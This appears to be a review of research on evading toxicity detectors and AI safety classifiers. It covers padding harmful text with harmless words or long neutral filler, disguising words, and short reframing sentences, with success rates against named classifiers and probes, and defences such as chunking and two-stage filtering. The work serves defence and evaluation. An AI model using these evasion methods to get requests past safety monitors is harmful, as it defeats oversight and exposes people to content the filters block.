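A less drastic defence is to add padded posts to the training data, which had worked in tests on spam filters. Gröndahl and colleagues retrained the six two-class detectors this way. On posts padded with common words, the retrained detectors scored within 0.07 of the original level or slightly above it. On posts padded with words from harmless posts, the largest remaining loss was 0.16.

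Retraining lowered the three-class detector's score on padded posts from 0.48 to 0.44 when the padding was common words, and from 0.45 to 0.30 when it was words from harmless posts. Retraining also didn't help the word-based detectors when the spaces were missing, because each post becomes a new "word" that the detector will probably never see again, but the character-based detectors recovered completely.

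As in Lowd and Meek's spam experiment, the attacker did not adapt, and the padding in the test came from the same sources as the padding in the training data.

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, tested another kind of padding on newer models. They added "distractors" by repeating harmless passages from a toxic comment at its end. "Only an idiot would move the article about the village" might become "Only an idiot would move the article about the village would move the article about the village". They also disguised toxic words by scrambling letters, substituting similar-looking characters or introducing misspellings.

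They compared BERT, Google's language model that interprets each word in the context of the whole text, with their own model, the Contextual Denoising Autoencoder (CDAE). The CDAE learns to restore disguised words from their spelling and the words around them. Context matters because *duck* can be a bird or a disguised swear word. The table gives recall, the share of toxic comments that each model caught.

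| Test | BERT, Wikipedia | CDAE, Wikipedia | BERT, Twitter | CDAE, Twitter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 91.4% | 89.4% | 72.1% | 74.2% |
| Distractors | 88.2% | 81.0% | 65.0% | 70.8% |
| Distractors, after retraining on them | 90.4% | 88.2% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Disguised words | 60.8% | 64.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% |
| Both | 60.4% | 59.7% | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| Both, after retraining on both | 76.5% | 73.3% | 44.6% | 59.6% |

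Disguising words did far more damage than adding distractors. The CDAE handled disguised words slightly better than BERT, but it had no special protection against distractors and lost more recall to them on Wikipedia. Averaging the two models' predictions gave the best recall after retraining, 79.9% on Wikipedia and 60.4% on Twitter.

The distractors came from the toxic comments, which is probably why they did less harm than the words Gröndahl and colleagues added. They diluted the insult but were not chosen to look like harmless posts. In spam terms, they were closer to neutral words than to good words. BERT was also a stronger model than the 2018 detectors, so comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of the padding from that of the model.

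Retraining BERT on both kinds of alteration as a defence modestly lowered its F1 score on unaltered text, from 0.685 to 0.653 on Wikipedia and from 0.730 to 0.685 on Twitter.

### What remained weak in 2022

In *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) repeated the "love" test on three systems that had done well in a 2019 research competition, on Perspective, and on a simple list of offensive words. The table gives the share of offensive tweets each system caught.

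| System | Unaltered | "Love" added | Spaces deleted and "love" added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition winner, based on BERT | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Runner-up, based on BERT | 69% | 55% | 55% |
| Three combined neural networks | 66% | 58% | 2% |
| Perspective | 68% | 67% | 30% |
| Word list | 54% | 54% | 54% |

Deleting the spaces did not affect the two BERT systems or the word list, because they first separated run-together words. Adding a similar step to the three combined networks raised their result from 2% to 33%.

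As Gröndahl and colleagues had predicted, the added word didn't reduce the number of offensive tweets that the word list caught, but the list had missed almost half of them to begin with. Rusert and colleagues measured only offensive tweets, so their figures don't include the false alarms that a word list would cause. They also added only one word, so their results don't show how well the BERT systems would have worked with fifty.

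The detectors were more vulnerable to word replacement. The researchers replaced the most incriminating words with substitutes, many of them learned from deleted tweets that automatic detectors had missed. The share of offensive tweets detected fell by 11 to 46 percentage points, depending on the system and the version of the attack. Even the word list's detection rate fell by 12 to 24 points.

Some of those losses may be legitimate, because the replacements sometimes changed a tweet's meaning. Human readers compared 50 altered tweets from a second collection with the originals and judged that 31 kept their full meaning, 17 kept part of it and two lost it.

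### Moderation services since then

Recent tests suggest that some services resist padding much better than others. *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (Kang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a collection of altered comments, half of them toxic. One alteration put random harmless words in front of a comment, and another added an introduction in which the writer posed as an expert. *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used the collection to test Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives the share of comments that each service labelled correctly, so guessing would score about 50%. The figures for unaltered text are calculated from the average losses reported in the study.

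| Alteration | Perspective | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | about 87% | about 84% |
| Random harmless words | 64% | 81% |
| Expert introduction | 66% | 84% |
| Repeated letters | 65% | 52% |
| Similar-looking characters | 65% | 51% |
| Abbreviations and slang | 51% | 51% |

Padding barely affected OpenAI's service, but altered words reduced its accuracy almost to chance. Perspective was vulnerable to both. The effect on ordinary posts is probably smaller, because the collection includes only comments that had already fooled another detector after the researchers altered them. Accuracy counts both missed toxic comments and false alarms, so some of Perspective's errors on padded text may have come from flagging harmless comments.

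The same study found that a detector retrained on one type of alteration did well on that type but poorly on most others, sometimes no better than chance. The researchers' own system, ContiGuard, learns each new type while training again on examples of the old ones, and uses a language model to suggest what an altered comment means. It correctly labelled 90% of the comments with random harmless words, but it had trained on that alteration too.

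Language models can also miss hateful sentences surrounded by harmless ones. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) mixed the two at random and asked three small open models to pick out the hateful, offensive or toxic sentences. The models found a smaller share of them as the amount of harmless text grew. Classifiers that judge requests to AI systems have the same problem.

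Checking each sentence separately avoids this but produces many false alarms. When Meta's Llama 3 classified sentences one at a time, it found 98% of the toxic ones in a collection of Wikipedia comments, but only 28% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. Classifying shorter lists together sometimes raised the share of flagged sentences that were toxic, but more toxic sentences were missed. Spam filters that score an email by its worst segment face the same tradeoff.

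Detectors still struggle with unfamiliar data, though less than they did in 2018. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. Amazon's service correctly classified 92% of the comments in one collection but only about 70% in two others. Perspective missed 21% of the hate speech in a collection of long, mostly explicit comments, and 75% in one where the hatred was implied.

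The services also still reacted to particular words, especially the names of minority groups. Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic. At least 185 of the flags were therefore false alarms.

General-purpose language models may adapt better to new material. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested them on 3,306 Bluesky posts without training them for the task. Depending on the model and the type of harm, open models caught 81% to 97% of harmful posts and passed 91% to 100% of harmless ones. Leading proprietary models did about as well. These were ordinary posts, so the results don't show how well the models handle padding.

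Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so platforms that rely on it will need a replacement. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested possible replacements on slurs that members of the targeted groups have reclaimed, where the same word can be an insult or a friendly greeting. Agreement with human judgements was low, including for models built for moderation. Adding definitions to the instructions improved some of the models' judgements and made others worse.

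## Language-model classifiers and long irrelevant text

Unlike a bag-of-words classifier, one built on a language model has some way to tell a threat from a court judgment that quotes it. It could therefore ignore padding without flagging every text that contains a suspicious word. Tests from 2026 suggest that some capable general-purpose models come close to this. But many smaller models that developers train to screen requests to AI systems miss most of the harmful requests they would otherwise catch when those requests are surrounded by enough neutral text.

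### How length can still hurt

A keyword filter gives *bomb* the same weight in every message. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them over many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens, so *bomb* gets different activations in a film review than in a threat. Adding a paragraph about gardening to a threat shouldn't change the model's classification, because the threat still means the same thing.

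Every language model has a limit on how much text it can process at once, and a classifier that trims longer inputs can't detect anything in the part it removed.

The attention weights on all the tokens add up to 1, so added text can also draw weight away from the few tokens that matter. Some classifiers average their scores over the whole text, which makes them vulnerable to padding in the same way as a keyword filter that averages.

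Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) point out in *LongGuard* that developers train and test safety classifiers almost entirely on short texts. A model that has rarely processed a harmful sentence inside a long, otherwise harmless document may not have learned that one such sentence is enough to flag the document.

### Up to 32,000 words of filler

Chen and colleagues tested 13 safety classifiers, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. They took harmful and harmless texts from 17 existing benchmarks and padded them with neutral Wikipedia passages to total lengths ranging from 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the classifiers caught 73% of the harmful texts at the shortest length but only 23% at the longest. The share of harmless texts they passed changed by only about one percentage point.

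The average hides large differences. The table gives the share of harmful texts caught by five of the classifiers.

| Classifier | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

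Part of WildGuard's collapse came from outputs that were not in a usable format. These made up about 40% of its outputs at the longest length, and the researchers counted them as wrong. An operator could instead choose to block the messages that produced them.

Chen and colleagues also padded the text with copies of the harmful passage to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. Detection fell by 18 points, compared with 51 when they used neutral filler. Length alone therefore reduces detection, but dilution seems to reduce it more. In six of the models, attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five as the total text grew 128-fold. This suggests that the models still focused on the passage far more than if they had weighted all the text equally, but not enough to keep detecting it.

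Splitting the text into pieces of at most 512 words, and flagging it if any piece looked harmful, recovered most of the loss. For the longest texts, the average F1 score of six classifiers rose from 0.40 to 0.79. F1 accounts for false alarms, but a large share of the test texts were harmful, and almost no ordinary traffic is. Checking every piece could therefore cause many more false alarms in real use than one would expect from the score, as it does when a spam filter scores segments.

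### The October 2026 comparison

Chen and colleagues mostly tested models built for safety screening. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, compared such classifiers with general-purpose language models that they had instructed to act as judges. Their eight systems were:

- five general-purpose judges, two from the GPT family and three from the GLM family;
- two purpose-built classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2;
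- Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that writes no text and returns probabilities for questions the developer sets in advance.

The researchers gave every system the same material, with 100 cases per condition, and applied the same rules to its answers. The tasks included moderating harmful requests and detecting phishing emails.

The researchers ran the long-filler test only on Jev and the five general-purpose judges. Without padding, these classifiers caught 79% to 89% of the harmful requests. Adding 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text let through at most 5% of the requests they had blocked. For the general-purpose judges, this may be noise, because they changed 5% to 9% of their decisions when the researchers repeated the same unpadded requests.

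However, Li and colleagues consider the result inconclusive. They had wanted to include borderline requests, where slightly weaker evidence could change the decision, but nearly all of their requests were clear-cut. Only five of the 79 that Jev blocked were close to its threshold, so the filler could have weakened the evidence in every case without changing many decisions.

The comparison also can't establish whether purpose-built classifiers perform worse, because it didn't include any. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that Llama Guard 3 would have performed worse, but those results come from different texts.

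Short additions that changed the apparent meaning of a message weakened the classifiers far more than long irrelevant ones did. Adding one sentence that changed the apparent aim of a harmful request got more than half of the blocked requests past the two GPT judges, and 9% past Jev. Li and colleagues note that passing these messages was not necessarily a mistake, since a harmless answer might satisfy the altered request. In the phishing test, a one-sentence false claim about the email made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing it had caught before. A filter that responds to meaning can be misled by statements that a word list would mostly ignore.

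### Averages and strongest signals

Running a second language model on every request takes a lot of computation. An activation probe takes less because it is a small classifier that uses the activations an AI model already computes when it processes a request. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that simple probes matched the performance of a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

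Google DeepMind found that long inputs could defeat such probes almost completely. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested the probes on harmful requests inside very long prompts and on harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

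A probe gives each token *j* a score *s*ⱼ and combines the scores into one for the whole prompt. The simplest method is to average them:

*S* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

An attention probe calculates a weighted average, with weights *a*ⱼ that it has learned to assign according to each token's activations:

*S* = (*a*₁*s*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ)

Another method keeps only the strongest signal:

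*S* = max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens scoring 4 each, harmless tokens score −1, and the probe flags anything above zero. With 20 harmless tokens added, the average score is 1.5. With 980 added, it is −0.9, and the request passes. The maximum score is 4 in both cases, so a probe that uses the maximum flags both. But if one harmless token in 100,000 scores above zero by accident, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine of them, and a probe that uses the maximum will almost certainly flag it.

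Kramár and colleagues' results follow this pattern. The table also includes two Gemini models that they instructed to classify the prompts directly. Their strongest-signal probes are slightly more complicated than the formula above because they add up the highest scores from several sets of learned weights.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
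| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe, weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe, strongest signal | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe, strongest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

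Switching to the strongest signal nearly eliminated the missed attacks, but this probe flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.3% of short ones. Two other versions flagged 44% and 82% of the long ones. A compromise that averages the scores within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest average worked much better. It reduces the effect of a single stray token and removes the effect of distant filler.

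Training on long prompts worked about as well. It cut the share of long attacks that the weighted average missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, so the original failure came largely from the training data. But it made training 22 times more expensive, because the activations for long prompts did not fit in the processors' memory.

A newer probe keeps a running summary of the conversation instead of averaging over it. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested it on long sessions of an AI agent carrying out computing tasks. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model, caught 72.7%. Detection still declined for both probes and language models as more text preceded a passage. The longer sessions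 also differed in content, so Alfano and colleagues do not attribute the decline to length alone.

### How much of the old weakness remains

There is a good case that language-model classifiers have largely overcome the weakness to padding because they understand context. Lowd and Meek found that adding 150 or fewer well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam past either of their filters, and an attacker who could send test messages needed only about 30. By contrast, thousands of words had little effect on the judges in the October comparison, and nearly a million tokens did not make Gemini 2.5 Flash miss more attacks. Even the probes recovered once the researchers combined the scores differently or trained the probes on long prompts.

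Padding seems to still work, though less well, at least against the classifiers that companies can afford to run on everything. Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks, and the most robust classifier in Chen and colleagues' test still lost 15 points. The encouraging result from the October comparison came from requests that were easy to recognise as harmful.

These tests also mostly measured the effect of adding neutral text, which is like adding neutral words to spam. None of the filler was chosen to lower a particular classifier's score, the way spammers choose good words. Someone who could query a classifier repeatedly might find text that works better than Wikipedia, but these tests did not measure how much better.

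### False alarms across all traffic

As for swamping, false alarm rates depend heavily on what people ask about. Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in their main test, which included a lot of cybersecurity work. At the same threshold, it flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, some of them more than a million tokens long. Three general-purpose models flagged between 0% and 0.09% of the coding sessions, although they classified whole sessions instead of monitoring every token.

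Language-model classifiers make more mistakes on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In the October comparison, the general-purpose judges flagged 9% to 17% of such requests and Jev flagged 27%. Li and colleagues also tried to fill the human review queue by adding an alarming-sounding remark to these requests. With the remark added, the GLM judges refused to pass 19% to 31% of them, up from 9% to 12%. Jev and the GPT judges showed no effect beyond their normal variation. Decoys can therefore still work against some language models, though these requests were already borderline.

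Even a very low flag rate produces many refusals when a classifier checks every request. Anthropic tested a newer system on a month of real traffic to its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. The system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, or 500 in a million (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). If, hypothetically, ten in a million requests were truly dangerous, at most 2% of the refusals would be correct.

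### A cheap filter before an expensive one

An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers increased the computation needed to run the AI model by 23%. The newer system needs less because it checks traffic in two stages. A probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate language model, whose score the system combines with the probe's. This takes about a fortieth of the computation used by an earlier design that ran a full classifier on every exchange.

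Probes use some computing power. Alfano and colleagues' probe reduced a busy server's output by 4.8% when it shared the server's processors, and by 0.6% with an extra processor. But *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) puts a probe's computing needs at roughly a millionth of a separate language model's.

The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it only sends messages on for a closer check. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, while the second stage catches 90% and wrongly flags 1%. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply, so the two stages together catch 85.5% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless ones. If 100 in a million messages are harmful, about 15% of the messages flagged by both stages are harmful, compared with 0.9% of those flagged by the second stage alone.

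*Agentic Security* (2026) warns that this gain disappears if both stages make the same mistakes, which is likely when they are the same model with different prompts. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and their language model were less closely correlated than those of two language models, which helps explain why combining the probe with the language model worked well.

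A second stage can't recover what the first stage misses. If the first stage is a keyword list, a harmful message without a listed word never reaches the language model. The list of offensive words that Rusert and colleagues tested caught 54% of offensive tweets, so a system that used it as a first stage could catch at most 54% of those tweets. Respelling would lower that limit. Padding would not affect a list that flags every message containing a listed word, but it could get a message past a first stage that averages its scores, even if the second stage would have ignored the padding.

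A broader first stage reduces this risk. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system whose first stage checks only whether a text is about biology, while the second judges whether the text is dangerous. Decoys about biology would all reach the second stage, but if that stage is automated, they would use computing power instead of reviewers' time. At worst, the operator would have to run both stages on every message.

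Sometimes no first-stage threshold offers a good compromise. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested a two-stage detector for overlays covering web pages, in which a low-compute image classifier chose which pages to forward to a more accurate one. Forwarding 75% of the pages kept only 86% of the overlays, and forwarding 36% kept 60%. The paper recommends running the accurate classifier on every page, and using the low-compute one first only when traffic is too heavy.
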